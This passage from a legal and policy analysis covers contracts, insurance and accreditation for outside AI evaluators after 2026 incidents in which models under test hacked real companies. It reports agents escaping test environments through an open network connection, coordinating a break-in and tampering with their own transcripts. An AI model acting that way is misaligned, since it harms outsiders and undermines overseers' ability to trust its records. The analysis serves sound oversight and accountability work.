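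A better insurance clause would name the amount of cover and the risks covered, including damage that a model causes to outsiders during a test. The lab should also read the policy's exclusions, because a certificate can show $5 million of cover even if the policy excludes AI. The clause can't guarantee that any insurer will sell such a policy or pay a claim.

### Notice, logs and access to records

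A notice clause requires one party to tell the other quickly when something goes wrong. The Court of Auditors' conditions require the contractor to report problems that affect its ability to provide the service, state when they began and describe what it is doing about them. Gray Swan had to provide weekly progress reports and attend weekly meetings.

Neither arrangement is ideal for a hacking test. An open internet connection might not affect the evaluator's ability to deliver its results, and a week is longer than many tests last. A lab and an evaluator would do better to set a deadline in hours, starting when either suspects that a model has reached a real system. The clause should apply to the lab too, since Anthropic found its own incidents and told Irregular three days later.

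Confidentiality terms can delay or prevent a warning to the victim. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the work an evaluator produces with them. One excerpt lets the other party disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but that party must try to limit what is disclosed. The excerpts contain no general exception for warning an organisation harmed by a test. An evaluator that found a break-in might therefore have to ask the lab before telling the victim, unless a law required the warning. A short exception for emergency notices would fix this with almost no burden on the lab.

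The parties also need to agree on who keeps the records. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't store what they send to the model or what comes back. This helps an evaluator keep its test questions secret, but if something goes wrong, the evaluator has the only copy of the records.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that transcripts aren't always enough. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available, so METR had to estimate them. Some agents had also tampered with their transcripts. A useful clause would therefore require timestamped network logs to be kept for at least as long as an outsider has to sue, somewhere the model can't reach them.

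A lab may also want the right to inspect those records. DSIT can audit Gray Swan and its subcontractors to investigate a suspected security breach, without having to explain the investigation's purpose. A lab with this kind of right could check whether an evaluator had tested the network as promised. The evaluator might reasonably want a similar right in return, particularly access to the lab's monitoring records after an accident.

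### Who controls publication

An outsider who hasn't sued often has to rely on what the lab and evaluator choose to publish, so the contract's publication terms can affect whether the outsider ever learns who was at fault.

Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, evaluators can use their work for research and non-commercial publication only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These are legitimate reasons, but a sentence blaming the lab for a faulty prompt could also contain confidential information, which would give OpenAI grounds to withhold approval.

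Some buyers go further and own the evaluator's work. AISI owns the intellectual property from a contract with the British AI company Faculty, according to Contracts Finder. Faculty must tell AISI before reusing it, and AISI can refuse with reasonable justification. A clause like this could help stop an evaluator from selling the same faulty scenario to several labs. It would also make testing more expensive, because the evaluator might have to build a new scenario for each client.

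#### METR's terms with OpenAI

METR has disclosed many of the terms of its Hugging Face investigation. On July 29, it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about matters such as what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

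Those exclusions cover much of what an injured outsider would want to know. METR could describe how the agents coordinated the attack but could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work. The report opens with a statement about how important the redactions were. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigation used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

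METR also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. No contract clause can remove that pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that US accident investigators get after a plane crash.

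METR had somewhat freer terms for an earlier review of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

#### The Anthropic–METR agreement

Anthropic says its agreement with METR also covers transcripts from outside the period of the four Irregular incidents. Both sides must agree to any extension beyond the first eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but that is weaker than a contractual right to more time.

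Access to transcripts from other periods is valuable because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. It should also let METR see whether the same behaviour appeared in tests that caused no damage.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. The Anthropic agreement clearly provides some of this, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether METR could run the models itself, who could redact the findings, or whether METR could assign blame for the open connection. The full agreement isn't public.

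The agreement also doesn't make METR responsible for the original damage, since METR didn't run those tests. A finding about the prompt or the network could still affect who pays by leading one company to settle.

### What clinical trials can teach

Drug companies and hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a commercial clinical trial, the drug company is usually the sponsor. It provides the drug and a detailed plan called the protocol, and a hospital or other research site treats the patients.

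The sponsor of a clinical trial commonly promises to indemnify the site if the drug or a procedure required by the protocol harms a patient. The promise doesn't cover harm from the site's own negligence or its failure to follow the protocol. The standard indemnity for commercial trials in Britain's National Health Service works this way. It also requires the hospital to report claims promptly and let the sponsor take over the defence if the sponsor asks.

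In an AI test, the lab would take the place of the drug company and the evaluator that of the hospital. Suppose the evaluator seals its network and follows the agreed plan, but the model escapes through a software flaw that nobody knew about. The lab would pay, because its product caused the harm despite the evaluator's care. If the evaluator had promised to close the network but left it open, the evaluator would pay, because the mistake was its own.

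This is a sensible starting point. It protects careful evaluators from the most unpredictable risk but leaves those that neglect basic checks responsible for the results. The lab is also better placed than the evaluator to know what its model might do and to spread the cost over many sales.

The comparison works less well when the test environment and the model both contributed to the harm, as in Anthropic's incidents. An indemnity that excludes losses "to the extent" of the evaluator's negligence would let a court divide the loss between the lab and the evaluator. If the indemnity instead excluded any loss involving the evaluator's negligence, a single mistake would leave the evaluator without protection, even if the lab had made worse ones.

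The evaluator also has more influence over an AI test than a hospital usually has over a commercial trial. The sponsor of a commercial trial typically writes the protocol, but Irregular designed its own scenarios and environment. A closer comparison may be a trial designed by an academic researcher, where the drug company supplies little more than the drug. Companies usually offer narrower indemnities for those trials, or none, because they have less control over what the researcher does. A lab could make the same argument about METR, but METR receives no fee that could cover the extra risk.

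Trial patients also consent after hearing the risks, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. The owners of a hacked database get neither protection. Yet trial patients often have better access to compensation. Under British drug industry guidelines, sponsors should compensate patients for certain injuries without proof of negligence, and EU law requires member states to have compensation systems for trial injuries. US rules are weaker. Researchers must tell patients whether compensation is available if a trial carries more than minimal risk, but no general federal rule requires anyone to provide it.

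Copying only the indemnity would therefore leave out the part of the system that helps victims most. Labs could add a promise to compensate outsiders directly, regardless of how they later divide the cost with the evaluator.

Letting the lab run the legal defence could also hurt the evaluator. The lab might want to settle quickly and blame the test environment, even if the evaluator has logs showing that the lab approved it. An evaluator should have its own lawyer whenever the two companies disagree about what happened.

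### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator charges a lab $400,000 for a hacking test. The model breaks into an outsider's systems and causes a $5 million loss. A court finds the evaluator 60% at fault and the lab 40% at fault, and the outsider can make either defendant pay the whole amount. The evaluator has $3 million in total assets and insurance, and the lab can easily pay $5 million. The example ignores legal costs and assumes the insurer pays in full.

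Without special terms, the law divides the loss by fault:

Evaluator's share = 60% × $5 million = $3 million

Lab's share = 40% × $5 million = $2 million

If the outsider collects the full $5 million from the lab, the lab can recover $3 million from the evaluator. If the outsider first collects $3 million from the evaluator, it can collect the other $2 million from the lab. Either way, the lab ends up paying $2 million and the evaluator pays $3 million, which is all it has.

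The table shows what different contract terms would do.

| Contract term | Evaluator pays | Lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $3 million | $2 million |
| Evaluator's liability to the lab capped at its fee, outsider collects from the lab | $0.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Same cap, outsider collects from the evaluator first | $3 million | $2 million |
| Uncapped indemnity from the evaluator | $3 million, though it owes $5 million | $2 million |
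| Full indemnity from the lab | Nothing | $5 million |
| Indemnity from the lab that excludes the evaluator's share of fault | $3 million | $2 million |

#### The cap may not save the evaluator

The cap protects the evaluator if the outsider chooses to collect from the lab. The lab then pays $5 million and can recover only $400,000 from the evaluator, assuming the cap covers this kind of claim.

But the outsider can sue the evaluator first, because the outsider never agreed to the cap. The evaluator then pays $3 million, which is exactly its share of the fault, so it can't claim any of that back from the lab as an overpayment. Whether the evaluator survives could depend on which company the outsider's lawyer sues.

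To avoid this, the lab could promise to reimburse whatever the evaluator pays outsiders above $400,000. The evaluator would then bear $400,000 and the lab $4.6 million, whichever company the outsider sued. The evaluator would still have a reason to check its network, because it would lose its whole fee.

#### The evaluator's indemnity may add nothing

Even an uncapped indemnity does not change the final split here. The evaluator has promised to cover the full $5 million, assuming the indemnity extends to the lab's own negligence, but it can pay only $3 million, so the lab still bears the remaining $2 million.

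The indemnity would matter more for a smaller loss. If the outsider lost $2 million, the evaluator would by law owe $1.2 million and the lab $800,000. With the indemnity, the evaluator would pay all $2 million. A lab that demands an indemnity therefore shifts to the evaluator the losses it could most easily afford itself, and keeps much of the cost of a serious accident.

#### When the lab's indemnity helps the outsider

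The outsider recovers its full $5 million in every row of the table because the court found the lab partly at fault and the lab can pay. If the court had cleared the lab completely and the lab had given no indemnity, the outsider could have collected only the evaluator's $3 million and would have lost the other $2 million.

A full indemnity from the lab could fill that gap, depending on its wording. In California, a promise to indemnify someone "against liability" generally takes effect as soon as that person becomes liable, while a promise covering only claims or damages generally requires them to pay first. The evaluator in this example couldn't pay $5 million first, so under the second kind of promise it might never collect the full amount from the lab. An indemnity against liability would avoid that problem and make the lab's money available for the outsider's claim. But an indemnity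 with the usual clinical-trial exclusion wouldn't cover this loss, because it resulted from the evaluator's own negligence.

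## Whether evaluation firms can insure the risk

An evaluator that owes an outsider several million dollars may depend on its insurer to pay most of it. But insurers wrote many of today's policies before anyone expected a model under test to break into a real company, and some newer policies exclude AI altogether. No evaluator appears to have published its insurance policy, so the best evidence is the standard wording of policies such a firm would normally buy.

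### Three policies that might pay

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers losses from mistakes in the policyholder's work. Technology firms buy a version that can cover liability for software errors and failures, according to the law firm Fenwick. This type of policy best fits Irregular's mistake, since running a sealed network was part of the service it sold. It also normally covers purely financial losses, which may be the only kind a hacked company suffers. But some of these policies cover only claims by clients, which would exclude a claim by a hacked outsider.

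Cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own costs after an attack, such as ransom payments, lost business, system recovery and legal fees. Many policies also cover claims by people whose data the policyholder failed to protect. In a test accident, however, the policyholder's own system attacks someone else. Rosanes writes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that standard cyber policies commonly cover attacks in which criminals use AI against the policyholder, but typically exclude or fail to address harm that the policyholder's own AI does to others.

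The hacked company may also have trouble claiming on its own cyber insurance. According to Rosanes, most current policies cover an attack only if it involves an unauthorised human actor or malicious code that a human attacker deployed, and a model acting by itself doesn't clearly fit either description. If the company's insurer does pay, it can usually sue the evaluator or the lab to get the money back.

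General liability insurance covers injuries to people and damage to physical property. It is poorly suited to a database break-in because the standard American form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. It would be more relevant if a model damaged machinery or hurt a patient by disabling hospital equipment. But professional liability policies often exclude bodily injury, and general liability policies for firms that sell expertise often exclude professional services. A patient hurt because an evaluator missed a danger could therefore have a claim that neither policy covers.

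### Exclusions that could defeat a claim

Nearly all liability policies exclude deliberate harm, which normally means harm that the policyholder expected or intended. An honest mistake about the network shouldn't trigger this exclusion, even though the evaluator meant the model to hack something. California law similarly bars insurers from paying for wilful acts but not for negligence. The hacked company therefore has a reason to prefer a negligence claim. If it proves under a hacking statute that the evaluator knowingly entered its computers, it may win the case but be unable to collect from the insurer.

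Policies also commonly exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder accepted it by contract. If an evaluator is 60% at fault for a loss but has promised to indemnify the lab for all of it, its insurer might pay only 60%. The standard general liability form does cover some indemnities, but only for injury and property damage. If a lab demands a very broad indemnity, insurance may not cover it.

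#### The AI exclusions

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so policyholders could argue that they covered it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" to hacking about twenty years ago, before insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and built a separate market for cyber cover.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) includes any trained system that can create content or responses, including code, so it would apply to all the models in the 2026 incidents.

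*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and finds that the AI exclusion applies to a later claim on that project. The builder could argue that AI had little to do with the accident, but an evaluator whose whole job is to test an AI model couldn't make that argument.

The exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, Lucas (2026) reported in November in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. These policies matter more to evaluators. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further by excluding the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions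 for Generative AI Exposures*.

The difference between these two wordings could matter to a lab, which might argue under the first that the evaluator was using the model, so the lab's own policy should still pay. An evaluator would struggle to avoid either exclusion. Haynes Boone points out that policies are negotiable, and an evaluator would need to negotiate hard, because a policy with such a broad exclusion would cover very little of its work.

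It is hard to say how common the exclusions are. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filings by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Its count covered policies for building contractors, and insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The count also leaves out most of the less regulated part of the market, where unusual businesses such as evaluators often have to buy their cover.

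### One event or several

Irregular's open connection affected tests for four labs and harmed several outsiders. An insurer could treat that as one event or as several. Insurers call this grouping of losses aggregation. It may change how much the insurer pays, because a policy often has a limit for each event, a higher limit for the whole year, and a deductible, the first part of each loss that the policyholder pays.

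A hypothetical policy has limits of $5 million per event and $10 million per year, with a $250,000 deductible per event. Four outsiders each suffer the same loss.

| Loss to each outsider | Total loss | Insurer pays if it was one event | Insurer pays if it was four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $12 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $200,000 | $800,000 | $550,000 | Nothing |

An evaluator would want to count the accident as four events if the claims were large, but as one event if they were small. The insurer would want the opposite in each case.

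An insurer could use a public statement by Irregular to argue that it owes only one payment for the Meta and Anthropic incidents. A spokesperson said that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular could answer that the tests took place months apart and, by Anthropic's account, used different scenarios.

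Whether the losses count as one claim or several would depend mostly on the policy's wording. Many professional liability policies treat claims from the same or related mistakes as one claim, which would favour the insurer if the losses were large. If the wording is unclear, most US courts look at what caused the losses rather than how many people suffered them. One open connection looks like one cause, although a lawyer could argue that each failure to check it before a new test was a separate mistake.

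These disputes can be expensive. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the insurers of the World Trade Center argued for years over whether the two plane crashes counted as one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, largely because the insurers had agreed to different wording.

Professional liability and cyber policies usually cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. An evaluator might therefore make a mistake in January, renew its policy with an AI exclusion in the autumn, and have no cover when the outsider's claim arrives the following year. It can usually protect itself by reporting the incident to its insurer before the renewal, so that any later claim falls under the old policy. But it can only report incidents it knows about, and Anthropic didn't find its January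 incident until August.

### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

Insurance also affects how carefully an evaluator works. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm, it loses only $30,000, so it has no more reason to prevent that accident than one that causes $30,000 of harm. Such a firm will take too many risks and spend too little on precautions.

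Suppose an evaluator has $3 million in assets and could cause a $20 million loss. Live monitoring would cost it $100,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the evaluator is strictly liable. Monitoring is clearly worthwhile for society:

Harm avoided = 1% × $20 million = $200,000 a year

But the evaluator can't lose more than it has:

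Evaluator's saving = 1% × $3 million = $30,000 a year

So it has a financial reason to skip the monitoring. Insurance could solve this or make it worse, depending on what the insurer can see.

| Evaluator's position | What monitoring saves it each year | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Could pay the whole $20 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| $3 million in assets, no insurance | $30,000 | No |
| Fully insured, and the insurer can see whether it monitors | $200,000 in lower premiums | Yes |
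| Fully insured, but the insurer can't see this | Nothing | No |

In the third row, a fair premium falls from $400,000 to $200,000 if the evaluator installs the monitoring. In the fourth row, the insurer charges the same premium either way, so the evaluator has even less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

The evaluator may not want full insurance anyway, because the premium is $400,000 and it expects to lose only $60,000 a year without insurance. Most of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that, if insurers can't observe how careful firms are, this may do less good than requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets.

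The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would accept monitoring as proper care, buying it removes the evaluator's whole 2% risk of liability, so monitoring becomes worthwhile once the evaluator has $5 million to lose, compared with $10 million under strict liability.

Shavell's argument applies better to some evaluators than others. Irregular is well funded and could probably pay the damages from a break-in at one company's database, while a small non-profit might not be able to. No evaluator could pay the full damages from a disaster at a hospital network or a power grid. The argument also leaves out the risk of losing access to the labs' models. And it doesn't explain Irregular's mistake very well, since checking the connection would have cost almost nothing. It better explains why an evaluator might skip expensive precautions,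 such as having staff watch every run.

#### What an insurer can observe

Shavell thought insurers could check fairly easily whether a firm had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to judge how well the firm trained its staff. A post from the research organisation LawAI, by an author who works for an AI insurer, describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, a precaution that is very easy to observe.

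An insurer could check some of an evaluator's precautions more easily than others. It could run an automatic test of whether a network is sealed, and could ask to see the logs, but it would find it much harder to tell whether tired staff with a 48-hour deadline had read an odd transcript properly. For now, insurers seem to know very little. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, cites a Lloyd's Market Association survey that found insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it.

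Some newer companies want to monitor their clients more closely. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This is close to what Shavell's argument supports, but Harbor had only just raised $10 million. By contrast, the AI insurance start-up Testudo promised customers a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping these audits is convenient for customers but gives Testudo less chance to reward careful firms with lower premiums.

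### What insurers sell now

Several insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, including Munich Re, AXA XL and the specialist Armilla AI. Most of it protects companies if their AI gives false answers, performs badly or infringes copyright. Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. That would probably be plenty for a break-in like those of 2026, so an evaluator's bigger problem is what the policies cover. In August, Rosanes found none designed for an AI agent that escapes from a test.

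Insurers' conditions for covering AI risks can be strict. Beazley, a British insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, but only after evaluating the tool. Before its launch, Testudo planned not to cover AI developers, or companies that customise the large models underlying other products. An evaluator isn't quite either of those, but it is very different from the kind of customer Testudo had in mind, a firm with a customer-service chatbot.

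Even AI labs can't buy as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

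Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they have few past claims to base a price on and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Ordinary insurance works because most policyholders don't have an accident in the same year. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. By Allen's account, it failed three outright, including the tests on the largest possible loss and on how much the insurer knows compared with the customer. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues, however, that cover worth billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

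#### How insurers reacted to the 2026 incidents

Although exclusions have spread, a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) in late August found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. The report, based partly on interviews with eight executives at major companies, named MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their policies. QBE said that losses remain covered if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

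Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. One, for losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations, could easily apply to an evaluator's mistake that affected four labs. Insurers might also decide that a costly decision by an AI agent that worked as designed is not a cyber event. A model that hacks the wrong company during a hacking test might fit that description.

In *When AI goes off-script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson suggested questions that insurers should ask before selling a policy, such as whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops the system from reaching others outside its scope. An evaluator that follows the practices Anthropic introduced in August could answer most of these questions well. No insurer appears to have announced a policy for AI evaluators.

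### Three ways to fill the gap

#### Cover under the lab's policy

A lab could add its evaluator to its own liability policy as an "additional insured", which is common in construction. This would suit a non-profit evaluator that charges no fee and can't easily afford a premium. It would also partly address the judgment-proof problem. Shavell suggested extending liability to richer parties that can control the firm causing the risk, and a lab can inspect an evaluator's network more easily than most insurers can.

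However, the lab's cover may not be large or broad enough for both the lab and the evaluator. They would share one limit, which copyright claims unrelated to testing could use up. If the policy had an AI exclusion, being added to it would help the evaluator little. The policy also might not cover lawsuits between the lab and the evaluator, which are likely when both made mistakes. An evaluator that relied on several labs for insurance would need to check each policy, and would be a little less independent of each lab.

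For accidents like those of 2026, the most practical option seems to be for the lab to buy a separate policy for each test, with its own coverage limit and no AI exclusion, if it can find an insurer willing to sell one.

#### A pool of evaluators

Evaluators could instead set up a mutual insurer, which its members own and fund. Shipowners have insured each other this way since the nineteenth century. The members would understand the work much better than an ordinary insurer does, and could require each other to pass inspections. They would also have a strong reason to expel a careless member, since they would be paying for its mistakes.

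But there may be too few evaluators for this to work. If ten firms each paid in $500,000 a year, the pool would have $5 million, and one serious accident could use it all. Several firms could also have accidents at the same time, because they test the same few labs' models. A new model that could escape one evaluator's environment might escape several in the same week. The labs could join and contribute most of the money, but they would then want a say in how the pool treated evaluators that had criticised them.

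#### State cover for the largest losses

A government could pay for losses above a threshold and leave the rest to private insurers. The US did something similar for terrorism after 2001, when many insurers stopped covering it. Under that programme, the government shares the cost only once insured losses exceed $200 million. Allen wants a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many companies at once. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument for government reinsurance of cyberattacks. US cyber insurance claims came to only about $3 billion in 2023, although the White House had estimated that malicious cyber activity cost at least $57 billion in 2016.

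If a government insured the worst losses, taxpayers would carry the worst risks of a very rich industry, and the labs and evaluators would have less reason to avoid a catastrophe. The government could reduce this problem by charging the labs a fee in advance or recovering the money from them afterwards. It could also make inspections a condition of cover, though like a private insurer, it would have difficulty telling how careful an evaluator was.

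State cover would also not cover the accidents so far, because the 2026 break-ins probably cost far less than any threshold a government would choose. The hacked companies would still depend on what the evaluator, the lab and their insurers could pay.

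## What accreditation would require and whether it would help

Labs and insurers find it hard to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. An accreditor could do some of this vetting for them and could turn away evaluators that couldn't pay for their mistakes. No country appears to accredit evaluators of the most capable AI models yet, although California has begun to set up something similar.

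### What an accreditor checks

Accreditors in most countries work from the same international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that run tests, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products. An evaluator that runs hacking tests is more like a laboratory, while one that declares a model safe enough to release is more like a certifier.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* lists the EU's requirements for notified bodies, which certify high-risk AI systems. These bodies don't evaluate frontier models, which come under a different part of the AI Act, but the requirements suggest what a regulator might ask for.

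To judge competence, an accreditor checks the staff's qualifications, watches them work and checks that their methods measure what they are supposed to. This is harder for AI than for steel or drinking water. Fathom, which campaigns for independent AI verification, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a model can respond differently to the same input, so one run proves little. Ordinary laboratories often have to test identical samples so that the accreditor can compare their results. Similarly, an AI accreditor could give several evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the accreditor knows about and see which of them find it.

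Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses and of that company's competitors, and bars it from selling consultancy that might compromise its judgement. A similar rule for frontier models could be awkward for Irregular, which earns fees from several competing labs and has also sold advice. Charging for an assessment isn't a conflict by itself, though, since certifiers depend on those fees.

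The rules on procedures are probably the most relevant to the 2026 incidents. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must agree on requirements with its customer and resolve any differences before it starts work. It must also keep technical records and, if it finds that some of its work was defective, decide whether to stop, repeat the work or warn customers.

The standards are weaker on security, at least for outsiders. Article 31 requires "suitable cybersecurity" and professional secrecy, which mainly protect the client. ISO/IEC 17025 covers test conditions largely because they can affect the accuracy of results, and its 2005 edition expressly excluded laboratories' compliance with safety rules. A hacking test could therefore give accurate results, satisfy most of the standard and still endanger other people's computers. An accreditor for AI evaluators would have to add its own containment requirements.

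### Rules that make testers insure themselves

The standards also differ on whether a testing organisation must be able to pay for its mistakes. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to have adequate arrangements, such as insurance or reserves, to cover liabilities from their operations. ISO/IEC 17025, which fits hacking tests better, has no such requirement.

Article 31 requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance", unless their country assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself, but it doesn't specify an amount. The EU's rules for medical-device certifiers are more precise, requiring cover that reflects the scale of the certifier's work and the risks of the devices it certifies. A similar rule for AI evaluators would require one that runs hacking tests to carry much more insurance than one that reviews a lab's paperwork.

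The closest existing rule for hacking tests comes from banking. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required some financial firms to have testers attack their live systems. Outside testers must have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

This rule would be hard to copy while suitable insurance is hard to find. An evaluator might be unable to qualify, or might satisfy a careless accreditor with a policy that excludes AI.

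Allowing reserves instead of insurance would help a well-funded company like Irregular more than a small non-profit. The accreditor could also accept an indemnity from the lab, provided it covered the evaluator's own negligence and didn't require the evaluator to pay the victim first. That would let poorer evaluators qualify without leaving outsiders to bear the loss.

### Schemes for evaluators of frontier models

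Several schemes now cover evaluators or auditors of frontier models, or would if they became law. They differ most on who decides whether an evaluator is good enough.

| Scheme | Status | Who decides that an evaluator qualifies | Must labs use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The lab | Signatories usually must |
| California's SB 813 | Law since September 2026, criteria due by January 1, 2028 | A state agency | No |
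| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 and now among the state's laws | No official body, apparently | Yes, every year, for large labs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress, in committee in September 2026 | The US Commerce Department | Yes, for the very largest labs |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026, under revision | The evaluator itself | Yes |

#### Voluntary standards

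Labs that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt in some cases, such as when they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must protect the lab's secrets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

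The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside tests. Those conditions help evaluators report honestly, but they do less to protect a company whose website resembles a test's fictional target. No accreditor appears to enforce AEF-1.

Governments have issued guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in 2026. The document calls outside evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI, but the network doesn't accredit them.

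Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit institute AVERI in January 2026 to push for external audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want a formal accreditation programme. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses and to clarify how insurance treats AI risks. They propose four levels of assurance to indicate how far a reader can trust an audit, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the lab tries to deceive the auditor. A test at the highest level might be more dangerous to outsiders, because the auditor would have deeper access.

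#### California's new law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", including technical expertise and independence from the company they assess. The agency must also consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an organization. An open connection in a hacking test would presumably count as a lapse.

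The law's definitions may exclude evaluators like Irregular. Only an "AI auditor" can become a verification organisation, and an AI auditor checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which is a different job from attacking a mock network for a lab. The law's criteria don't mention insurance, although the agency could add it.

Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

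SB 813 gives labs much less legal protection than its backers once proposed. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This seems sensible because an audit is some evidence of care but can't show that a particular test was safe.

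#### Licences in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a licensing system, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before a House committee in September. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the bill would require labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier.

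The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verifier applying for a licence to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a list of subcontractors. The Commerce Department would revoke the licence if the verifier strayed seriously from its plan, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the lab had ignored the warning.

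An applicant must also show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which Irregular might struggle to do. But a licensed verifier could hire a specialist such as Irregular to run the hacking tests, and would stay fully responsible for the assessment. The bill doesn't make clear whether the verifier would have to compensate an outsider harmed by its subcontractor.

For liability, the most important part is an immunity clause. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A similar clause was already in the June draft, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

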